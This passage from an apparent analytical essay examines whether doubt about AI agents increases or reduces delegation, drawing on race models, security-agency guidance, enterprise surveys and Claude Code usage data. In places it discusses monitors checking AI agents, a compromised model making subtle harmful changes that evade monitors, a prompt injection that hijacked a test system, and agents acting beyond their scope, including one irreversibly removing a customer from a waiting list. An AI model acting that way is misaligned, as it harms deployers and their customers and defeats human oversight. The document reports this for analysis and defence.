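Several arguments go further and treat doubt as a cause of delegation. The most developed is that a country or company should deploy first because its rival's AI may be uncontrolled. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses two players who can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. It is worth *V* to whoever deploys first, and π is the chance that it does what its developer intends. If it does not, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. When the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are

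Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect which is better. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. If *I* is 10 and π is 80 percent, each player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5. But if *D* is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

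This is still the weaker claim. Doubt about the technology slows the race a little, because a model that may not work is less likely to deliver the prize. If π falls to 40 percent, the players wait until the prize is worth 25.

Haste appears when a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Leading then has the further benefit of keeping the more dangerous system out of use, and the prize at which the player will deploy falls to

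V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self.

If the player thinks it has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival has a 75 percent chance, the threshold drops from 12.5 to 6.25. If *D* is also 200 instead of 100, the threshold drops to zero, and the player would deploy even for no prize. In an earlier draft, *The Suicide Region* (2025), Tan concludes that when each player believes it is more likely to succeed than its rival, a limited AI disaster could speed up the race by making them take the possible catastrophe more seriously.

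In the formula, haste depends on the difference between a player's two estimates. The player must trust its own model, or at least trust it more than the rival's, and when both players do, at least one of them is wrong. If a player becomes equally less confident in both systems, the threshold rises and it waits longer, so the formula doesn't show that doubt in general causes haste. A government may also fear a hostile state's AI without doubting it, because the AI may work exactly as that state intends.

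In SC Media's *The deferral trap*, David Mussington, a former senior official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that waiting is not a safe default when attackers are already using AI. Hackers linked to China have placed themselves inside American infrastructure networks, ready to disrupt them, and Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. While defenders wait, attackers' tools improve and defenders gain none of the hands-on experience they need to supervise AI well.

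In terms of the earlier calculation, Mussington is arguing that people underestimate the cost of delay. The payment company was better off waiting a month if trials had more than a 15 percent chance of exposing a serious fault. If the threat of attack makes that delay four times as costly, waiting is better only if the chance is more than 60 percent.

But Mussington wants faster adoption without more autonomy. He would require a person to judge an AI system's more important outputs before anyone acts on them. That may be impossible when an attack takes seconds. Ships already use automatic defences against incoming missiles because people react too slowly. In 2016 Robert Work, then the second most senior official at the Pentagon, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

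Speed is therefore a good reason to delegate some defensive actions, especially reversible ones. The payment company can let an agent block a suspicious login at night, because an engineer can unblock it in the morning. But the pressure to delegate comes from the attacker's abilities, and doubt about the company's own agent still counts against delegating to it, because the agent, if compromised, would have access to the systems it guards.

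Developers already use AI to monitor AI, which makes it a better-supported example of doubt leading to delegation. Suppose the payment company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the company adds a monitoring model that catches nine of the ten. The monitor now selects which actions an engineer sees, a task the company would not have delegated if it had trusted the agent. Managers may also feel reassured enough by the monitor to give the agent ten times as much work. Ten harmful actions would then get through each day, as many as before the company had a monitor. But a company that fully trusted its agent could have expanded the agent's work without waiting for a monitor. Doubt leads companies to delegate checking to AI, but it doesn't clearly increase the autonomy of the agent they doubt.

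A company might also deploy a model to find out whether it is safe. In Tan's model, safety improves with the time spent on research before deployment. But if people learn mainly from watching a system in use, they learn little by waiting, and an unsure company has a reason to deploy early. This argument is sound for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, but not for a backdoor.

This view also fails to show that doubt increases delegation. An unsure company that runs a trial is still delegating less than one that fully trusts the model, which would skip the trial and give the model the whole job. Leaders who distrust their own officers may have a stronger motive to automate, but that is doubt about people rather than about AI models.

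### How rivals can slow each other down

Tan's result depends on treating the rival's advance as given. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better to slow down even if the other kept racing.

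Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they slowed to the pace of safety research. Under the model's assumptions, the firms are jointly better off holding back once racing carries an annual disaster risk of more than about 5 percent. Greater fear of disaster can therefore restrain rivals, provided each can see the other holding back. Restraint is harder when firms conceal their best AI models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

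Trust between the firms matters as well as trust in their models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and learns of a stop only after a delay, low trust leads both to race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

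A firm may be able to slow its rivals without an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one company can credibly commit to more safety work and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less reason to fear losing. In Hendrycks's account, the cautious company falls behind instead. The outcome depends on whether rivals believe the commitment and respond to it before they have taken the cautious company's market.

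Haste can also make a country or company lose the lead it was meant to protect, as Cruise's failure suggests. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the United States could weaken itself in the same way by building insecure AI into its defences, since adversaries would look for the flaws and use them. Scharre therefore advises governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" and to spend visibly on testing. Rivals have more reason to believe a country's promise to be careful if the country has paid for the laboratories and staff needed to keep it.

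## The view that doubt changes what is delegated

The payment company can let its agent install page layouts alone, still require an engineer's approval for anything that moves money, and log every action so that it can trace faults later. It can also give its most sensitive work to a supplier it trusts more. People who hold the third view expect most deployers to respond to doubt in this way. They think total autonomy may rise or fall, but that doubt mainly changes which tasks deployers delegate and under what safeguards.

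Suppose the company delegates a type of change whenever the engineer's time it saves is worth more than the expected harm, which is the chance that a change is harmful multiplied by the cost of that harm. Delegating a page layout saves $20, and a harmful one costs $100 to fix, so the company delegates layouts if fewer than 20 percent of changes are harmful. A change to the refund software saves $200 but could cost $20,000, so the limit is 1 percent. A change to the accounts that receive payments saves $50 but could cost $50,000, so the limit is 0.1 percent. If bad news about the model makes the company raise its estimate of harmful changes from 0.5 to 2 percent, refund software changes move from the agent to the engineer, while the agent still handles layouts and the engineer still handles the payment accounts.

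Even there, the company may not go back to manual approval. Suppose it can spend $100 to try each change on a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which reduces the possible cost to $2,000. When the company put the risk at 0.5 percent, this precaution was not quite worth the money. At 2 percent, delegating without it loses $200 per change on average, while delegating with it gains $60. The company therefore keeps delegating but now pays for the precaution.

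The calculation assumes that harmful changes are scattered at random and that somebody notices them. A compromised model could save its harmful changes for the refund software and make them too subtle for anyone to notice and withdraw. Limiting access gives better protection against such a model, because an agent that cannot reach the payment accounts cannot redirect payments, whatever its aims. In Choi's model of a firm facing security breaches, restricting each agent's access was also one of the two remedies that let the firm deploy more as AI improved.

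### Grounds for trust

Deployers also differ in what they accept as a reason to trust a system. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence, aviation and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else. Their reasons for believing a system met this standard fell into four groups, and many organisations relied on more than one.

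Operational trust rests on results. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines pointed out that thousands of crew members had long worked to schedules from algorithms they could not inspect, and said it was important to keep measuring the outcome. This approach works when feedback is quick, but works badly when failures go unnoticed or a single failure is catastrophic. The developer found AI most valuable for rearranging crews during a disruption, when results appear within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning.

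Engineers build trust in a system by testing it in stages. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies described breaking a customer's wish for one-button operation into about 250 parts and taking each one seriously. When engineers once extended a $5 million vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, it went off course after its third obstacle, still in a controlled environment, and set off its emergency shutdown. This approach is weaker for AI because the test methods are often missing. An architect of driver-assistance systems, who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, said of his field, "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually".

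People who rely on statistical trust accept that a system will sometimes be wrong and check whether its errors stay within an agreed margin. An architect of defence surveillance systems was content to let agents try a problem 100 times if they reached an acceptable answer quickly enough. His team watches for gradual drift away from acceptable behaviour. But when a prompt injection in an internal test made the system talk about puppies instead of ships, the only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which erased everything it had learned.

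Under containment-based trust, people assume that the model can't be trusted and rely on the system around it. The head of a national government's digital platform never gives a language model access to citizens' raw personal data. A telecommunications architect wants one AI system to write software and another to check it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work. Containment is expensive because it can require duplicate models and separate data stores.

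The four grounds address different kinds of doubt. Measured results, agreed error margins and staged tests deal well with an unreliable model, but all three can miss a backdoor. Only containment limits the damage from a model that has fooled everyone, and it protects only the systems and data that the model cannot reach.

One interviewee, who works on modernising companies' old software, is close to a pure example of the third view. "I don't trust AI at all," he said, yet his organisation runs autonomous agents that analyse and update old systems. People keep control of the important design decisions, and the agents' output must pass a series of checks. Doubt has shaped the work the organisation gives to agents but has not stopped it from using them. But Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, so the 18 interviews cannot show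 how common this response is.

### The advice of security agencies

The third view is also close to official advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the American National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends that organisations sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that a person approve high-impact actions in advance. It also says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

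The agencies also recommend extending autonomy in steps and withdrawing it after failures. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods of testing and securing agents mature. They say some repetitive tasks may not need an agent, because an organisation could automate them more simply or stop doing them.

An invented case in the guidance shows why the agencies care so much about permissions. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can now alter contracts and approve payments. The company's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Logs can help investigators afterwards, but in this case narrower permissions would have prevented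 most of the damage.

Even minor tasks can have irreversible effects. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A deployer may therefore underestimate the risk if it classifies tasks by what it asks the agent to do, and not by everything the agent could do along the way.

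Some companies divide work as the agencies recommend. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes how Duke Energy, an American utility, uses agents to coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid but leaves the decisions to its engineers. At DBS Bank, a chain of 70 to 80 specialised agents helps prepare a credit memo, but staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are obviously low-risk.

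### What companies report

An early survey fits the third view well. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked 603 business and technology leaders about AI agents, with sponsorship from the automation company Workato and from Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2025) reported that 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or noncore work.

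By the second half of 2026, the evidence was more mixed. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that companies had become less willing to let agents change live systems without review. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, covered the same survey from the security company Illumio, so their matching figures count as one piece of evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covered a larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, and Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, covered one by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). The last column below gives respondents' answers as the articles describe them.

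| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | VentureBeat, a technology news outlet | Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allow certain production changes on automated test results alone, or are building towards it within a year |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | Illumio | 70% now leave to AI decisions and actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier; 49% can see and audit everything an agent does |
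| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | None named; Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval |
| EMA | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security | 65% have seen agents act outside their intended scope |

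Illumio and Cequence sell security products, so they benefit if companies worry about uncontrolled agents. VentureBeat has a less obvious incentive to favour a particular answer, but its samples are small and self-selected.

#### Whether VentureBeat's fall is real

The figure was 75 percent in VentureBeat's July survey. A fall of 19 percentage points in a month is large enough to suggest that different people may have answered. Renascence, which summarised the July results, reports that 108 enterprises took part that month. If the same share of them deployed agents as in August, the comparison is between about 90 respondents in July and about 118 in August. The fall would then be nearly three times the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

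People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44 percent of the July sample and 53 percent of the August one, which should have raised the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes. In July, that share was 88 percent among final decision-makers at companies with agents. If they made up the same proportion of respondents at those companies as of the whole sample, the figure for everyone else there was about 65 percent. With August's larger proportion of decision-makers, the total would have been about 77 percent if neither group's views had changed. It fell because the figure dropped to 61 percent among final decision-makers and, by the same reasoning, to about 50 percent among the others.

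The samples may still have differed in other ways. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. A jump that large suggests that the August respondents worked at rather different companies, although companies can adopt a tool quickly.

The July figure may also have been unusually high. In VentureBeat's June results, reprinted by *Machine Learning Times*, two-thirds of enterprises allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes. If that figure covers all respondents, including those without agents, the equivalent for August is 47 percent, which is still a fall from June.

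The 56 percent includes plans as well as current practice. In August, 32 percent of respondents at companies with agents said unreviewed changes were already allowed, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24 percent were building towards allowing them, and plans are much easier to drop than working systems. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent. The first view explains that rise well, while the restriction to low-risk changes fits the third view.

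Plumb notes that the survey cannot show why companies became more cautious, but past failures are one plausible reason. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61 percent had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

VentureBeat's July results, however, seem to contradict this explanation. According to the full title of that month's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, enterprises "burned by a bad eval" were the most likely to remove people from the process. If failures had made those companies distrust their agents and delegate more as a result, this would be rare evidence that doubt causes delegation. But causation could easily run the other way, because a company that gives its agents more work has more opportunities to see them fail, and it may have decided to remove human review long before the failure.

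#### How the other surveys bear on the three views

Illumio's respondents often sound as though competition or convenience has overridden their doubts. Of the 1,100, 62 percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place, and 56 percent were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. The 70 percent who delegate decisions that once needed approval may include companies that have handed over only minor ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much autonomy each company has handed over.

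The same people endorse the third view in principle, since 69 percent thought it more important to restrict AI's access than to foresee each possible threat. Yet when Illumio asked for their two main controls, only 25 percent named an explicit definition of what an agent may do. Among those willing to accept more risk, 47 percent allowed autonomous actions in production and just over half allowed them in test systems. If these companies were sorting tasks by how much harm a mistake could do, the gap between the two figures should be much wider.

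The Vanson Bourne figures are harder to apply to agents, because they include older automation that follows fixed rules, which a company can leave unsupervised without trusting an AI model's judgement. They are more useful as evidence that competition pushes companies to move faster without removing their doubts. Of the respondents, 87 percent said their company must authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, and 91 percent of that group also said that their approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. Governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45 percent, compared with 26 percent for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

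EMA provides the clearest sign of companies stopping agent pilots. Its respondents had ended or indefinitely paused 30 percent of them, and security risk was a major factor in nearly half of those cases, or about one in seven of all pilots. But 46 percent of organisations were already extending agents across several departments, and only 32.7 percent limited agents to the access they needed.

Each view thus explains some of what companies report. None of the surveys can show how much doubt reduces delegation, because none included a question about what the same companies would hand over to a model they fully trusted. The third view is strongest at explaining which tasks companies choose and weakest at explaining the permissions they grant.

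### Why policy, permissions and use diverge

Different people often control these things. At the payment company, an executive might write a policy that agents may not handle refunds without approval. An engineer then sets up the agent and gives it access to the whole payments database, because working out which records it needs would take a week. The employee who uses the agent every day may approve its requests without reading them. An executive who answers a survey will describe the policy, which is the strictest of the three.

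The engineer's shortcut is common. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and do not want to disrupt the work that made it useful. He said they intend to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Organisations can also be more confident in their controls than the facts justify. Among EMA's respondents, 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, nearly three times the share that actually limited access in that way. Among Illumio's respondents, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent could audit every action.

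Employees can also ignore a policy they understand. A manager at a Canadian health care company told Vanson Bourne's researchers about uploading company information to an AI app despite knowing it was less secure than the company's own systems. Managers may not know how often this happens, and Pogorelec points out that the survey records what they believe their teams' systems are doing.

The opposite can also happen, as when a company allows an agent to work for hours but its staff, out of habit or caution, stop it every few minutes. Observing what people do with agents avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show why they do it.

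### How users' choices change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent.

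Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step (approval, in the terms used earlier) to watching the work and stepping in when necessary (supervision). This supports the third view, because the form of oversight changes as people learn where the agent goes wrong.

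The results have other possible explanations. New users may not have found the setting yet, and people who distrusted Claude Code may have quit before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users. Users who interrupt 9 percent of turns may also check far fewer than 9 percent of actions, since a single turn can contain dozens of them.

The longest periods of independent work also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may also have contributed.

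Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. Deployers thus appeared to be doing what the security agencies would recommend three months later.

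But software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and most changes to software are easy to undo whether or not the deployer has thought about it. Claude made the classifications, and it could see only single actions, not the customer's whole system. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would still take 8,000 irreversible ones.

People were also less involved in complex work, playing some part in 67 percent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. If doubt determined where people put their safeguards, they would probably watch an agent more closely when it was writing a large program than when it was editing one line, although complex work is not necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic thinks human involvement was lower partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number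 of steps grows.

Approval had become a weak check even where users kept it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests. But when Claude presented plans before starting work, users rejected 39 percent of them. Many people seem to have stopped supervising individual actions and to reserve their attention for the overall direction. A survey that asked whether people approve the agent's actions would not detect this change.

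### Whether safeguards increase the total

Safeguards that address people's doubts may also make them comfortable enough to delegate more. The payment company's managers, for example, expanded the agent's work after adding a monitor. This is a form of risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster after putting on a seat belt.

At the government platform that hides personal data from its models, about 94 percent of development staff use generative AI every day while managers are still writing the rules. Bosch and colleagues think containment is why the organisation can tolerate such wide use. The security agencies intend something similar when they recommend extending autonomy in steps, since each successful step is a reason to take the next.

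The change to Claude Code's default setting in August 2026 is a more direct case. Anthropic replaced most permission requests with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The agent can now work longer without a person, and among business customers, users of the new mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Some of that difference may be because busier teams adopted the mode first, but the mode was partly intended to allow longer independent work.

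More delegation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and secretly replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have been unusually careless, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

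If the figures held in practice, people would miss 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and the check would miss 11 percent. Users could then give the agent nearly eight times as much work before as many dangerous commands got past the check as had got past people. If they gave it 25 percent more work, about 84 percent fewer would get through.

The answer differs for harm the check cannot detect. A subtle flaw that a compromised model adds to payment software may look like an ordinary change to both the person and the check. If neither catches any of these flaws, 25 percent more work means 25 percent more of them. The payment company's managers would see fewer obvious accidents and might reasonably feel safer, even though they were more exposed to hidden flaws. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

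Safeguards that exist mainly on paper are worse, because they reassure people without protecting them. A manager who wrongly believes that an agent has only the access it needs may give it more work as a result, and EMA's figures suggest that many managers hold this mistaken belief.

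## When fear of being overtaken outweighs fear of a bad model

Suppose the payment company and its only competitor are each about to buy the same AI agent. Each can let it install software changes on its own from the start, or first spend one period on tests that will show for certain whether it is safe. A safe agent earns each company 10 a period. An unsafe one costs any company that deploys it 100, and the company then withdraws it.

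Waiting hurts a company if its competitor deploys, because the competitor attracts customers who then stay. If the agent is safe, the competitor earns 10 in the first period and 18 in the second, which leaves only 2 for the company that waited. This lasting gain from deploying before a rival is called a first-mover advantage.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is unsafe. If the competitor deploys early, the payment company expects 20(1 − p) − 100p from doing the same and 2(1 − p) from waiting. If the competitor waits, the payment company expects 28(1 − p) − 100p from deploying alone and 10(1 − p) from waiting too. In both cases it does better to deploy early when

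18(1 − p) > 100p,

which is true if *p* is below about 15.3 percent. If the two companies could decide jointly, they would compare 20(1 − p) − 100p each with 10(1 − p) each, and would deploy early only if *p* were below about 9.1 percent. These are the payment company's expected earnings when *p* is 15 percent:

| | Competitor deploys early | Competitor waits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company deploys early | 2.0 | 8.8 |
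| Payment company waits | 1.7 | 8.5 |

The payment company and its competitor each do slightly better by deploying, whatever the other does. So both deploy and expect 2.0 each, although they could have expected 8.5 each if both had waited. This is premature deployment, which means deploying earlier than the competitors would if they decided together.

Below 9.1 percent, the doubt is too small to justify waiting, even for a company with no competitor. Above 15.3 percent, both companies wait, although each could still get ahead if the agent turned out to be safe. Competition changes the decision only between those figures, where the companies would wait if they had no competitor. People who think doubt slows delegation and people who think competition overrides doubt could therefore both be right about the same two companies, at different levels of risk.

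### What moves the limit

Let *g* be a company's profit in one period, *a* the later profit it loses by starting after its rival, and *L* the loss from an unsafe agent. A company deploys early if

p < (g + a) / (g + a + L),

while the companies jointly would do so only if *p* were below g / (g + L). In the example *g* is 10, *a* is 8 and *L* is 100.

If the company that waited could win back its full share of customers, *a* would be zero and both limits would be 9.1 percent. If it lost every customer, *a* would be 10 and the competitive limit would rise only to 16.7 percent. But if the second period stands for five years of business and is worth five times as much, the company that waits loses 40 in later profit, and each company will deploy at any risk below 33.3 percent. The joint limit is still 9.1 percent. How much doubt competition can override therefore depends heavily on how long a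 lead lasts.

The size of the loss matters as much as the lead. If an unsafe agent costs the company 50 instead of 100, the competitive limit rises to about 26.5 percent and the joint limit to 16.7 percent. The extra deployment is reasonable if the company halved its loss by making changes easier to undo, but it might instead have left its customers to bear the other 50. In that case, at a risk of 20 percent, both companies would deploy, and each would expect to earn 6 while imposing an expected loss of 10 on its customers.

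These limits apply to managers who weigh expected gains against expected losses, and real managers often do not. Also, neither company races when racing has a negative expected value, whereas firms competing to build AGI might.

### Firms that wait for each other

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses a more general version of this game. (Jay Pil Choi is not the Sukwoong Choi who modelled security breaches.) Its two firms are AI developers, and the paper gives several reasons why a developer's lead might last. Users' questions and corrections help improve a model, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one, and customers find it hard to replace an agent that has learned their habits. A company that only uses an agent may have a weaker advantage, because its competitor can buy the same agent later.

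The worked example is a special case in which tests are perfect and both firms' models have the same faults. Choi and colleagues also allow for tests that miss some unsafe models and for faults that only partly overlap. They assume that tests never flag a safe model as unsafe and that firms keep the results private. But once a firm deploys a model, everyone learns by the end of the period whether it is safe.

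In the analysis, harm grows with a firm's share of the market, which can produce a race driven by the fear of missing out. Suppose a payment company that deploys alone serves the whole market in the first period, earning 20 if the agent is safe and losing 200 if it is not. It would deploy alone only if the risk were below 12.3 percent. If its competitor also deployed, the two would split the customers and the losses, and the limit would be 15.3 percent, as before.

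At any risk between those two figures, each company deploys if it expects the other to deploy and waits if it expects the other to wait. At a risk of 14 percent, each company expects 8.6 if both wait and 3.2 if both deploy. A believable promise to wait would stop this race, because neither company would gain by breaking it. In the original example a promise would not be enough, because a company that broke it would earn more.

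#### Too little deployment

Competition can also make companies too slow to deploy. Suppose tests reveal nothing, both companies use the same agent, and a company that starts late still earns the full 10 in the second period. At a risk of 20 percent, a company that goes first expects to lose 4, because its expected profit is 16 and its expected loss is 20. The other company can wait, deploy only if nothing goes wrong, and expect to earn 8. Together they would expect to gain 4 if one went first, but each would rather go second. As a result, neither deploys the agent or learns anything about it.

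Choi and colleagues find that as the risk rises, a market can pass from premature deployment to this kind of mutual waiting, and then to a stage at which nobody would deploy early even if the firms decided jointly. In one version, a failure costs a firm as much as it would earn in one period with the market to itself. If a firm that deploys first keeps three-quarters of the market, their formulas imply that both firms deploy early at risks below 50 percent, and are right to do so, at least from their own point of view. Deployment is premature at risks of 50 to 60 percent, there is too little early deployment at 60 to 73 percent, and nobody deploys early above 73 percent.

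These percentages are high because the loss is small compared with the profit, so they are not estimates for real AI models. Even within its range, each kind of mistake occurs only at some combinations of test quality and shared risk. Choi and colleagues assume that when two outcomes are possible, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause premature deployment at higher risks too.

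#### Shared faults and better tests

Firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their models are more likely to share the same faults. If the payment company's agent is safe, a competitor's similar agent is probably safe too, so the company can expect to compete for its customers later, which makes an early lead more valuable. In the worked example, the competitive limit falls from 15.3 percent to about 14.4 percent if the two companies use different agents with unrelated faults.

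Different kinds of doubt may therefore have different effects. Misalignment is more likely than a secret loyalty to affect every developer's model, so the same level of fear about misalignment should slow a race less, although the difference is small in this example.

Better tests do not necessarily stop a race to deploy. When both firms' models have the same faults, a firm that expects its rival to deploy can learn whether its own model is faulty by watching the rival's, so a better test of its own does not make it more willing to wait. But better tests do increase what both firms would gain from an agreement to wait.

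Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for instance by supporting open-weight models, and encouraging developers to use a wider range of methods. They also calculate how much of the harm a firm should bear. If customers gain 2 for every 1 the firm earns in profit, the firm should bear a third of the harm. Making it bear all of the harm would leave it too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit. The right liability rule aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, but it does not stop them from racing each other.

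### Uncertainty about rivals

So far each company has known how strong its competitor is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams may not know how strong their competitors are. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

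Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's skill, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas. In the middle column, skill ranges from 0 to 2 and a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. In the last column, skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5 and a team thinks losing is half as bad as a disaster. The narrower range of skill gives cutting safety more influence on who wins.

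| What the teams know | Skill matters more, bitter rivals | Skill matters less, milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a team that knows its rival is close behind. A team without this information can only choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill or only their own depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how much skill matters.

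In this race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their analysis, two states compete for a military technology, and a parameter *m* measures how decisive a lead is. The probability that a state wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where its lead is the difference between the two scores. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2, and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20.

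Revealing both states' capabilities can then make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the weaker one cannot catch up by cutting safety. If they learn that they are close, each cuts safety to get ahead. This second effect is stronger when small leads are decisive, so secrecy is safer in that case, while openness is safer when luck matters more. With the values Emery-Xu and colleagues use for illustration, the switch between the two happens when *m* is about 6.

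They suggest that races become more decisive as researchers get closer to success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily, kept its results secret and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

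Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In that case, fear of a rival outweighed fear of the technology. But uncertainty about Germany can't explain all the risks the project took. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

Their example of harmful secrecy is the supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles in 1957, and the US Air Force privately estimated that they could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. This fits the claim that a state is more reckless when it wrongly thinks it is behind. However, the United States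 had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth.

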